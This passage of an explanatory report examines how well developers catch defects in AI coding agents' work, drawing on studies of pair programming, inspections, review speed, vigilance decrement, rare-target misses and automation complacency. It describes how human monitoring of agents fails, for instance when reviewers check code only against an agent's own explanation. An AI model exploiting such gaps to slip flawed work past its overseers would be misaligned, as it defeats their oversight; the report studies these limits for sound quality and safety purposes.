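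Other differences make the watcher's job harder. A human driver types slowly and stops often, and the pauses give the navigator time to think. In the team with two keyboards, navigators often jumped in when the driver hesitated. An agent gives fewer such openings. It can write a wrong line without hesitating, and an average Claude Code prompt produces about ten minutes of reading. Agents also don't tire, which may prevent some mistakes late in the day, but the developer still tires and can't rest by switching to an easier role.

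A developer who hands a whole task to an agent is less involved than a navigator who expects to type again in a few minutes. The developer can take over at any time but seldom needs to be ready to, and may not have helped design the solution, which makes them more like an onlooker. Planning the work with the agent first would restore some of the shared understanding that pairs have, which watching alone does not provide. A developer who also asks the agent to explain its choices is doing something more like navigating.

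A colleague's presence may make a human driver more careful, but an agent cannot detect that a silent developer is reading along. Watching can improve the agent's work only if the developer steps in or uses what they notice to write a better instruction next time.

Pairing and watching an agent also differ in the labor they add. Pairing takes a second programmer away from other work for the whole session, which is why effort rose by 84% among the consultants. An agent can run with nobody present, so watching it adds one person's time for the length of the run. That hardly matters for a typical turn of under a minute, but watching a 45-minute run takes substantial time that the developer could instead spend testing the result.

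If the consultants' results apply to AI agents at all, watching is easiest to justify on complex work that the agent would often get wrong alone. A developer who doesn't know the code is also most likely to fall silent during such work, as the less expert partners did.

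## How many defects does reviewing finished code find, and is pairing better?

Most of the pairing experiments compared two people with one person whose code nobody else read. But the second person can also review the code after it is finished. Developers working with agents already rely on this more than on live watching. If a later reviewer finds as many defects in less time, there is little reason to watch an agent's code as it appears.

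### Inspections at IBM

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal way of reading code that IBM teams had been using for about three years. An inspection usually takes four people: a moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. They all study the code beforehand. At the meeting, one of them, usually the programmer, paraphrases the code, covering every piece of logic and every branch, while the others look for errors using checklists. They note each error without discussing how to fix it. The programmer makes the fixes later, and the moderator checks that every item on the list has been resolved.

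In the bookshop example, the programmer would have to tell three colleagues that delivery is free on orders over $50, while they had the original request for "$50 or more" in front of them. One of them might well notice the difference.

Aetna, an American insurer, used inspections in 1975 on a program of about 4,400 statements. Fagan lists where its errors came to light:

| Stage | Errors found per 1,000 statements | Share of errors found |
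|---|---|---|
| Inspections of the design and the code | 38 | 82% |
| Unit tests (tests of each part separately) | 8 | 18% |
| Acceptance tests and six months of use | 0 | 0% |

The 82% covers two inspections, one of the design before coding began and one of the code, so it isn't a catch rate for reading code alone. In a case from IBM's systems programming, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

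About half the errors Aetna's inspectors found were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. An omission doesn't show up as a faulty line of code, but the inspectors could see what was missing because they had the design in front of them.

Fagan defines the efficiency of an inspection, which is the same thing as its catch rate, as

errors found by the inspection ÷ errors present before the inspection

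Nobody knows how many errors a real program contains, so Fagan had to use the ones that inspections, tests or six months of use turned up. If Aetna's program had another 10 undetected errors per 1,000 statements, the inspections caught 38 out of 56, or 68%. If it had another 30, they caught 50%. A company that tests carelessly also finds fewer leftover errors, which makes its inspections seem more effective.

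Later estimates for inspections run from about 50% to 90%. Any that come from real projects have the same problem, and silent defects are the most likely to be missing from the count. For example, a shop could occasionally overcharge a customer whose basket comes to exactly $50 and hear no complaint for years.

### Programs whose defects are known

To measure a true catch rate, researchers need programs whose defects they already know. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 known faults in total. Some were mistakes by the original programmers, and the researchers seeded others. The participants were 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and 42 advanced students.

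Each person checked three programs, using a different method for each. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these descriptions into one of the whole program and compared that with the specification. They couldn't run anything. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, including boundary values, and ran the program without seeing its code. In structural testing, they read the code, devised tests that ran every statement and only then compared the output with the specification.

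| Method | Share of faults found, all participants | Faults found per program, professionals | Faults found per hour, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 54% | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Functional testing | 55% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Structural testing | 41% | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Reading worked best for the professionals, even though they mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the code had no comments. The professionals had a written specification to check each program against and spent an average of 2.75 hours on it, but readers still missed nearly half of the faults.

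One fault was nearly the reverse of the bookshop bug. A program that indexed publications by keyword should have used only words longer than three letters, but it also used three-letter words. Basili and Selby class this as a computation fault, and readers found 71% of the faults in that class. Readers found 43% of the faults that send a program down the wrong path, compared with 67% for functional testers. For faults in how one part of a program uses another, readers found 47% and functional testers found 31%. Readers also found omissions about as often as other faults, probably because they could see from the specification what should be there.

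So a team that both reads and tests a change should catch more defects than a team that does only one. This is an advantage of checking afterwards, when the reviewer can run the whole program.

Running the program doesn't guarantee that anyone notices the result, however. The participants' tests made 68% of the faults visible in the output, and they noticed 70% of those:

0.68 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

In the other 30%, the wrong output was visible, but the tester didn't report it despite looking for faults. Someone watching an agent has the same problem when the evidence is on the screen but doesn't stand out.

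The professionals also thought they had found 75% of the faults, when they had found 50%. Code readers estimated their own results most accurately, while functional testers' estimates had no relation to their results. Some people found none of the faults in a program and others found all of them, and years of experience explained little of that variation. A team therefore can't safely assume that a confident senior reviewer has caught most of the defects.

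Security flaws can be even harder to find, because code can meet its specification and still let an attacker in. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to flag code as vulnerable.

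In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) showed 146 people code with a single common flaw, a failure to check input safely before using it. The researchers later warned those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability. Many then found it, but 60 people, or 41% of the total, still couldn't. These 60 were looking at the right code and knew something was wrong with it, so inattention doesn't explain why they didn't recognise the flaw.

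### What reviewers find in everyday work

Few teams now hold formal inspections for every change. Typically, a programmer opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the shared code), and one or two colleagues read the diff when they have time, leave comments and approve it.

Many of the problems reviewers find don't affect whether the program works. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% didn't affect the software's visible behaviour but made the code harder to understand or change, for example through a confusing name or duplicated logic. Such problems cost money later, so reviewers are right to raise them.

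Bacchelli and Bird found something similar at Microsoft, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Developers and managers there said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only about one in seven of the review comments the researchers sorted concerned a defect. Suggestions for improving the code were twice as common. The defects reviewers raised tended to be small logic errors. Reviewers had the most difficulty understanding the change and the reasons for it.

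Neither study reports what share of the existing bugs reviewers caught. If two reviewers each find five bugs and leave 15 other comments, their reviews look the same in these data, even if one change had five bugs and the other had 50. The share of functional bugs could also be low because programmers had already removed most bugs by testing.

The difficulty of understanding a change matters more when an agent wrote it. The developer who gave the agent its task at least knows what they wanted when they read the diff. A colleague who reads it later may have only the pull request's description to go on, and if the agent wrote that too, it can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. The bookshop agent would probably have described its change as free delivery on orders over $50, and a reviewer would have found that the code matched the description.

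### A live partner against a later reader

*Two controlled experiments concerning the comparison of pair programming to peer review* (Müller, 2005) is the closest test with human programmers of checking code live versus afterwards. Müller ran the experiments in 2002 and 2003 with 38 computer science students at the University of Karlsruhe, who worked on two small but tricky programs. One found where a cubic polynomial equals zero, and the other solved a shuffled puzzle within a set number of moves.

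The students wrote one program in pairs, running their code whenever they liked and stopping when they thought it was finished. Each student wrote the other program alone, and at first could compile the code but not run it. Another student, who didn't know who had written it, then spent about an hour checking a printout against a checklist and writing down any errors. The first student used these notes to correct the program, tested it and decided when it was done.

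Müller then ran 100 tests on every program. Anyone whose program passed fewer than 95 saw which tests had failed and fixed the errors until at least 95 passed. Without this step, developers who stopped early would seem efficient merely because they had left more errors behind. In earlier experiments the participants had decided when to stop, so a difference in effort could come from the method or from how soon people were satisfied.

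Müller's *Should we use Programmer Pairs or Single Developers for the next Project?* breaks down the time. The shares of tests passed come from much larger test sets he ran afterwards, with 15,000 tests for the puzzle and 700,000 for the polynomial.

| | Pairs | Solo developers with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed when the developers thought they had finished | 55% | 42% |
| Person-minutes up to that point | 440 | 389 |
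| Person-minutes of forced rework | 107 | 123 |
| Total person-minutes | 547 | 512 |
| Tests passed at the end | 97% | 97% |

The pairs had better programs when they first declared them finished, but had spent more time on them. Once both groups had to reach the same standard, the pairs' total cost was 7% higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Müller concludes that the methods are interchangeable in cost.

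The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The experiments produced only 19 results for pairs and 23 for solo developers, and the times varied widely. A rough calculation from that spread suggests that pairs could need anywhere from 20% less developer time to 34% more. Müller calculates that reliably detecting a difference as small as the one he observed would take 1,936 developers. The experiments do make it unlikely that a pair needs twice as much developer time as a solo developer with a reviewer, as a manager might expect from putting two people on one job.

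The gap between 55% and 42% doesn't measure a difference in catch rates either, because a single mistake can cause anywhere from a few test failures to thousands. The pairs could also run their code from the start, whereas the reviewers read programs that nobody had run. Müller chose this so that reviewers would expect to find errors and authors would write more carefully. But reviewers may have spent part of their hour on mistakes that a first run would have exposed.

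Two conditions of the study may have favoured the pairs. The students had signed up for a course on Extreme Programming and probably liked pairing to begin with; only one of them rated reviews as more effective than pairing. The reviewers were also anonymous and couldn't explain their notes, and one student complained that the error descriptions were meaningless. But Müller points out that pairs may need longer tasks to show their strengths.

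His result depends on counting the driver's time. Partners each spent an average of 220 minutes before they thought they had finished, while a reviewer spent 63. The totals were close because pairs finished sooner, which also saved the driver's time. When an agent does the typing, only the second person's time counts. If agents worked at a student's pace, live watching would take three and a half times as long as review.

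But agents work much faster than students. Watching a 45-second turn may take far less time than reading the result. Müller's reviewers needed an hour for an average of 124 lines, which an agent might write in less than a minute. A person who watches those lines appear spends less time than a reviewer would, but also reads much less carefully. Pairing and reviewing took the students equal time, but we can't infer from that how many errors watching an agent would catch.

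### Pairs against inspection teams

*An empirical comparison between pair development and software inspection in Thailand* (Phongpaibul and Boehm, 2006) reports two further experiments, one in a classroom and one in industry, that favour pairing more clearly. In the classroom, the pairs needed 24% less effort than the inspection groups and produced better products. In industry, pairing took about 4% more effort but left about 40% fewer major defects.

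To illustrate the industrial result with invented numbers, suppose a project with inspections takes 1,000 person-hours and ends with 50 major defects. The same project with pair programming would take 1,040 hours and end with 30. That is two extra hours for each major defect avoided, which most companies would gladly accept.

The results may differ from Müller's because the kind of review was different. In his experiments, one person read a solo developer's code for about an hour. The Thai comparison used inspections, in which several people spend time preparing and then meeting. Pairing can take fewer person-hours than solo work with a four-person inspection, but as many as solo work with a single reviewer.

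The 40% figure also needs support from other companies. Phongpaibul (2007), in *Experimental and analytical comparison between pair development and software development*, describes four classroom experiments and only one in industry. Phongpaibul and Boehm suspected that Thai culture might have influenced their results, so they repeated the comparison with graduate students at the University of Southern California. Most of those students were from India, so the repeat experiment was a poor test of how Americans would do.

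In 2002, Tomayko compared a team using Extreme Programming, which includes pairing, with a team using the Team Software Process, a more formal method that includes inspections. According to Müller, the Extreme Programming team produced 9.6 defects per 1,000 lines of code and the other team produced 19.7. Pairing may have contributed to the lower figure, but so may other differences between the methods, such as Extreme Programming's constant testing. Müller doesn't credit the difference to any single technique for the same reason.

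Together, these comparisons give pairing a modest advantage in quality, and it costs between 24% less and 7% more than the alternative. Some of that advantage may come from designing the program together, which a developer who silently watches an agent doesn't do.

### Reviewing pull requests from agents

The largest records of people reviewing agent-written code come from open-source projects, where pull requests are public. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected more than 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code. Projects accepted the agents' pull requests less often than people's. The agents also made it much easier to submit code, which left more for people to review. One developer opened as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years.

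In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them (about 475), and 54.9% of those (about 261) went in without further changes. The other merged ones needed revisions, often to fix bugs, update documentation or follow the project's own conventions.

Reviewers evidently had some effect, since nearly half of the merged changes were revised first. But a merge rate measures how often reviewers accept changes, not how many defects they catch. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code permission prompts has the same weakness. The 261 unchanged pull requests might have been correct, or reviewers might have missed their defects. A rejected pull request might have contained a bug, duplicated someone else's work or added a feature the project didn't want.

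The agents have also improved a lot since 2025, so projects may now accept more of their work. A higher merge rate could result from better code, less careful reviewing, or both.

The developer who ran the agent could usually watch it, read the diff and fix mistakes before submitting these pull requests, so the project's reviewers saw only the errors that were left. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, the developer catches half of them and the reviewer catches half of the remainder. Together they catch 75. If the developer stops checking because a reviewer will look anyway, the total falls to 50, though the reviewer's catch rate is still 50%. The reviewer would also leave twice as many comments, so the project might wrongly conclude that review had improved.

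To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to trace later bugs back to the merged changes that introduced them. That takes months and leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed. A security scanner is quicker but cruder. Baumann and colleagues scanned code that developers had already committed, so the possible weaknesses the scanner flagged had got past any checking the developers did. The scan can't show how many other weaknesses the developers caught before committing.

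## How do change size, speed and fatigue limit what a person can find?

The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment checked no more than about 130 lines an hour and still missed about half the faults. Common advice for developers is to review 200 to 400 lines at a time and to stop after about an hour. Much of this advice comes from one company's data.

### The Cisco reviews

For ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, a conferencing product, before merging it into the shared code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes the data from 2,500 of these reviews. Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a change was longer than 200 lines, and they also found fewer when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The article calls 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

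Smart Bear Software ran the study, and Cisco used Smart Bear's review tool, Code Collaborator. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that the reviews were "lightweight", with no meetings or printouts. The company had an interest in showing that such reviews work.

A bigger problem is that defects found per 1,000 lines isn't a catch rate, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. As Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the company didn't trust the defect log, so it read the discussions in 300 reviews. It counted every change that a review prompted as a defect, so a better variable name would count. By that definition, 61% of the reviews found no defects.

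Reviewers also found defects at a similar hourly rate whatever the size of the change. That could produce the drop above 200 lines if they didn't spend longer on bigger changes. Suppose a reviewer finds six defects an hour, spends an hour on every change, and all code has 50 defects per 1,000 lines:

| | 200-line change | 1,000-line change |
|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 10 | 50 |
| Defects found in an hour | 6 | 6 |
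| Found per 1,000 lines | 30 | 6 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 12% |

This reviewer is just as alert on the large change but has a fifth of the time for each line. If time per line is the limit, a large change needs more hours, and splitting it up helps only if the reviewer then spends more time in total. Another possibility is that small changes contain more defects per line, for example because many are fixes to tricky code. Then the number of defects found per 1,000 lines would fall as changes got larger, even if reviewers caught the same share of them.

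The study doesn't show which explanation is right. According to Conley, it found no clear link between the size of a change and how fast people read it, which counts against the idea that reviewers hurry through big changes. The data also can't support a precise catch rate, although Smart Bear Software's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says that reviewers who keep to the limits will find 70% to 90% of defects.

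### Slower readers find more

Better evidence on speed comes from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write a series of small programs and log their time and every defect. From the seventh program on, they review their own code before compiling it. Compiling and testing then expose defects that the review missed, so researchers can estimate what share the review caught.

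Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of this data, covering 371 and 246 programs. Reading speed still mattered after they allowed for each programmer's ability. Programmers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code.

Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, gives more detail from the same course:

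| Programming language | Caught at 200 lines an hour or slower | Caught at faster speeds |
|---|---|---|
| C | 52–53% | 42% |
| C++ | 53–55% | 44% |

The gap is about ten percentage points. Programmers did much worse in the 28 fastest reviews, most at well over 1,000 lines an hour, where they caught an average of 19% of the errors.

Whether a review was faster or slower than 200 lines an hour explained only about 2% of the variation in catch rates. Paulk found no speed at which performance clearly changed, and so no reason to prefer a limit of 200 lines to one of 150 or 250. In his statistical model, each extra hour of review per 1,000 lines raises the catch rate by two to four percentage points. Slowing from 400 to 200 lines an hour adds 2.5 hours per 1,000 lines, which would raise the catch rate by five to ten points. If those lines contain 50 defects, the reader would spend an extra half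 hour to an hour for each additional defect caught. That time is worth spending on a payment system but probably not on a throwaway script.

Programmers chose their own speed, so slowing down may help less than the model predicts. Careful people may both read slowly and find more defects. Stopping to record each defect also takes time, so some reviews may have been slow because they found more. These programmers were also checking code they had just written and hadn't yet compiled. Paulk cites research in which such reviews caught a larger share of compile errors than of design errors. Agent code that already passes its tests would contain few of those easier compile errors.

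Two other sources give less support for a speed limit. Paulk also studied 162 formal inspections on a long-running, high-reliability project that recommended fewer than 250 lines an hour. The 31 inspections that went faster caught 72% of defects, compared with 61% for the rest, although the difference could be due to chance. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) tested NASA's inspection rules for code, designs and other documents. Before 1995, teams that kept to the recommended number of pages per hour averaged 15.6 defects per inspection, compared with 7.4 for the others. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, which is no real difference.

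Reading speed matters at the extremes, since nobody can check code they have barely looked at. Between about 100 and 400 lines an hour, a reader who slows down can expect to find somewhat more errors, but differences between readers may matter more.

### Where the one-hour limit comes from

The AgileConnection article argues that reviewers shouldn't read for more than an hour because they shouldn't read more than 400 lines at once or more than 400 lines an hour. That doesn't follow, because a reviewer could spend two hours on 400 lines without breaking either rule. The article also says that concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes, but doesn't name the studies behind this claim.

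Fagan proposed an older limit of two hours in 1976. He wrote that most inspection teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered once they had done something else, but he gave no data for this. His guideline speeds for systems software were 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, yet the Aetna team, whose results were among his best, prepared at 709 lines an hour and inspected at 539. Fagan expected each organisation to replace his figures with its own. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) did this at Bell Labs, basing its recommended speeds on several hundred inspections and the results of later tests.

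NASA also recommended meetings of under two hours. Shull and Seaman found that longer meetings uncovered more defects in total and per page, but fewer per hour of work. This is consistent with teams slowing down but still finding defects. The evidence is weak, because only 36 inspections in their data ran over two hours and some of those may have been several meetings logged as one.

An hour is a sensible time to take a break, but no study cited here shows that reviewers suddenly catch far fewer errors after that.

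### How much code there is time to read

At 200 lines an hour, each line takes 18 seconds. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's data lasts about 45 seconds, which gives a watcher time to read two and a half lines properly. The table compares this with faster reading:

| Reading speed | Lines read in 45 seconds | Time for a 400-line change |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 2.5 | 2 hours |
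| 500 lines an hour | 6 | 48 minutes |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 12.5 | 24 minutes |

At the rate in the last row, a person is barely reviewing the code. According to AgileConnection, a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

An agent's writing speed is harder to estimate because much of its output isn't code. Anthropic found that an average prompt led to 2,400 words of output in sessions up to April 2026. If a third of those words are code and a line holds six words, the prompt produces about 133 lines, which take 40 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. An agent that finishes in five minutes would be writing 1,600 lines an hour, eight times that reading speed.

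The one-third, the six words and the five minutes are guesses, and a few very long turns raise the average number of words. But even with quite different guesses, the agent still writes code faster than a person can read it. If only a tenth of the words are code, the agent writes 40 lines, which take 12 minutes to read. The person could keep up only if the agent also took 12 minutes, about 16 times as long as the median turn.

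Many turns involve little or no new code, and a developer can keep up with those. The bookshop agent changed one line of the delivery code and one test. A developer could spend 18 seconds on each of those lines within a 45-second turn, if the display showed them early enough. The calculation shows only that a developer can't read every line of a substantial change as the agent writes it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. Developers do much the same when they follow an agent's plan and file names and leave the code for later.

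Reading an agent's code later doesn't shorten the work. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows the team down any more, but verification, code review and security do. In a study by MIT and Wharton researchers, reported by Quartz (2026), AI tools increased releases by 20% and the amount of code developers produced by more than that. Checking probably explains part of the gap, though releases also wait for product decisions and approvals.

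### Attention during a long watch

What a person can find depends on how long they can concentrate as well as how fast they read. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how long people can concentrate, because wartime radar operators seemed to miss submarines late in their shifts. His participants sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face. A pointer moved one step every second, except that 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps. Participants had to press a key when they saw a double jump.

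The people in Mackworth's experiment missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly, to 28% in the last half-hour. Researchers call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. It largely disappeared when Mackworth had people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

A falling catch rate can mean that people have become worse at telling errors from correct work, or that they have become more reluctant to object. In the second case, false alarms fall too. If a watcher's catch rate drops from 80% to 70% while the false alarm rate drops from 10% to 5%, then under the standard model of signal detection, this person can still tell errors from correct work about as well as before but needs more evidence to object. A reminder that errors are likely might help this person, whereas someone who can no longer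 tell the difference needs a rest.

Judi See and colleagues combined 42 vigilance studies in 1995 and found that whether people really become worse at telling signals apart depends on the task. Relevant features included how fast events arrived, whether people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, and whether the task involved perception or meaning. Someone watching an agent must follow fast events and remember the request, which should make the decline worse. But few vigilance experiments use anything as complicated as code, so Mackworth's percentages don't apply to watching an agent.

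Mackworth's clock test ran for two hours without a pause, and most of the decline came after the first half-hour. A typical agent turn takes less than a minute, and then the developer reads the result, thinks and types something. The closest match to the clock test is the rare 45-minute run watched from start to finish. A developer who moves quickly from turn to turn all afternoon will get tired too, but that is ordinary fatigue from hard work, which is more varied than watching a clock.

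### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also miss things because they have stopped expecting them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on images where they found nothing.

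Some of those misses may have happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. In a 2007 experiment, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers correct their previous answer, and the extra misses mostly disappeared. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections in their luggage search, but people still missed tools much more often when tools were rare. Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to a hospital's normal workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those mammograms, compared with 12% when they read the same images as a batch in which half showed cancer.

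A radiologist knows roughly what a tumour looks like, but a developer has to work out what a line does before deciding whether it is wrong, and "greater than 50" looks normal. There is no reason to expect the same 30% for developers, but they are probably similarly tempted to stop searching early. Most of the sampled reviews at Cisco found nothing, so reviewers there had good reason to expect nothing from the next one.

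Not all agent errors are rare, though. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, users objected after nearly half of Claude Code's turns. A developer who objects that often is unlikely to expect perfect work. The effect should be strongest for errors that a developer may never have seen an agent attempt, such as a command that deletes real data.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

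A related problem is automation complacency, where people check a machine less because it has usually been right. Bainbridge described the irony that companies automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. The operator also loses practice at the job, and needs that skill most when the machine fails.

Her paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the main test in 1993. Volunteers used a simplified flight simulator in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system failed to correct a fault, and they had to step in. They caught about 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept switching between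 high and low. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all of the failures even with constant reliability.

That last result matters for anyone running several agents. The problem arose when people divided their attention, and they took it away from the task that seemed to need it least. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't fix it.

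A failed gauge is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, but a developer who gives an agent full attention can still miss a silent defect. The near-perfect results for people with a single task are therefore too optimistic for code. However, agents fail unevenly and may do ten tasks well, then misread a simple request. This could keep a developer as alert as the people with the unpredictable system.

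The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". Someone who checks a reliable gauge as often as they should will still miss some failures, because they will sometimes be looking elsewhere. On this view, a missed failure shows poor judgment only if the person checked less often than the risk justified. A developer who ignores an agent fixing typos in a draft may be making a good decision.

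An agent's explanations can also make its work look safe. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added comments to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found very few defects. Authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the comments, or reviewers might have checked only that the code matched the comments. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the comments or raised questions about other parts of the code. Conley leans towards the second and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines that authors had explained, but the study doesn't report this.

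Agents explain nearly everything they do, and a reviewer who only checked the code against the explanation would approve the bookshop bug.

### The strain of checking AI output

Fatigue would matter less if AI tools made the rest of the job easier. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60 people on three Python tasks. They compared working without AI to working with three kinds of assistant: suggestions inside the code, a chat window and a structured form for prompts. All three assistants used the same language model, so any difference between them came from their design.

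With AI, people reported less workload, finished sooner and wrote more correct programs. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and an index of "verification load", the work of checking and repairing the AI's output, explained part of the rise. The index combined failures, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities.

It is less clear that checking caused the fatigue. The researchers controlled which assistant people used but not how much they checked, and tiredness itself makes people pause more and make more mistakes. The tasks took place in one session, except for a small follow-up the next day. The study also didn't test whether tired people missed more errors in an agent's work, which is what matters for someone watching one.

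*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found the opposite effect on workload in an experiment on understanding existing code. AI help increased the load for both small and large pieces of code and for people at every level of experience. People who knew Java well read more efficiently without AI, but the extra load from AI was no smaller for them. The paper's explanation is that people still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's answers with their own understanding.

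The two results can fit together, because an assistant that writes code removes some work and adds some checking, whereas one that explains code may add checking without removing much. Watching an agent is more like the second case, because the agent has already taken over the typing and the developer still has to understand and compare. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time, and participants described this move from doing the work to supervising it.

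### If agents make fewer mistakes

The obvious reply to all this is that better agents leave less to find. If so, a lower catch rate may not matter, and Wolfe's luggage experiment supports that. Apply the miss rates to 1,000 images at each frequency:

| Images with a tool | Tools present | Share missed | Tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

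People got four times worse at finding tools, yet they missed less than a tenth as many.

The same sum works for agents. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and its user catches 60%, so 40 get through. A better agent makes 20 errors in the same number of tasks. The user has relaxed and catches only 30%, but just 14 get through. In general,

missed errors = tasks × errors per task × (1 − catch rate)

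With these catch rates, the better agent leaves fewer missed errors than before as long as it makes fewer than 57 errors per 1,000 tasks, since 57 × 0.7 ≈ 40. If it made fewer than 40, fewer errors would get through than before even if the user stopped checking.

The total number of missed errors can rise again if the developer hands over more work. With 5,000 tasks instead of 1,000, the better agent makes 100 errors and the developer misses 70, compared with 40 from the worse agent, although the developer also gets five times as much done. The kind of error matters too. If the agent stops making typos but still occasionally deletes a database, 14 missed errors could do more damage than the worse agent's 40.

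As agents improve, the user also has to spend more time checking to catch each error. At first the user catches 60 errors in 1,000 tasks, or about one in every 17 tasks. With the better agent, the user catches only six, or about one in every 167. If each check takes a minute, the time needed to catch one error rises from about 17 minutes to nearly three hours. At that point, a developer might reasonably stop checking routine work and spend those hours on the few changes that could do serious harm.

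## Do developers catch errors in AI suggestions before accepting them?

Size and speed matter much less with code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot. When a programmer stops typing, the tool shows a line or a short block of code in grey at the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or types something else to reject it. Unlike with an agent that edits files on its own, the programmer sees every suggestion before it enters the file and can take as long as they like to check it. In the bookshop example, a completion tool would show the developer "greater than 50" before adding it, so a developer who accepted that line either didn't read it or didn't recognise the error.

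### Early experiments on security

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first tests. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks that are easy to solve in an insecure way. Thirty-three could put questions to Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the later coding agent of the same name), in a separate window and copy its answers. The other 14 worked without AI, and everyone could search the web.

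| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the programming language C, gave mixed results. On the folder task, one participant asked for a function that refuses to open files outside a folder called "safedir". The participant accepted the model's code, which checked that the file's path began with that name. But a path can begin in a folder and then lead back out of it, so the function could still open files outside "safedir".

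On every task, participants with AI rated their solutions as more secure than participants without AI rated theirs. Those who trusted the AI most also tended to write the least secure solutions. On the folder task, participants with insecure solutions rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions.

The sample was small, so each person in the group without AI accounts for seven percentage points in the table. Once Perry and colleagues adjusted for programming experience and security training, the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

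*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller effect, if any. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write the functions of a shopping-list program in C, and half of them got AI suggestions at the cursor. Three of the researchers then read all the code for vulnerabilities. The students with AI had slightly fewer severe vulnerabilities per line, and a statistical test indicated that their true rate was unlikely to be more than 10% higher than the other group's. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites this as "only 10% more security bugs", but 10% was the limit the researchers set for their test, not an increase they measured. Per function, the students with AI had slightly more severe vulnerabilities (2.21 compared with 2.09) because they wrote more code.

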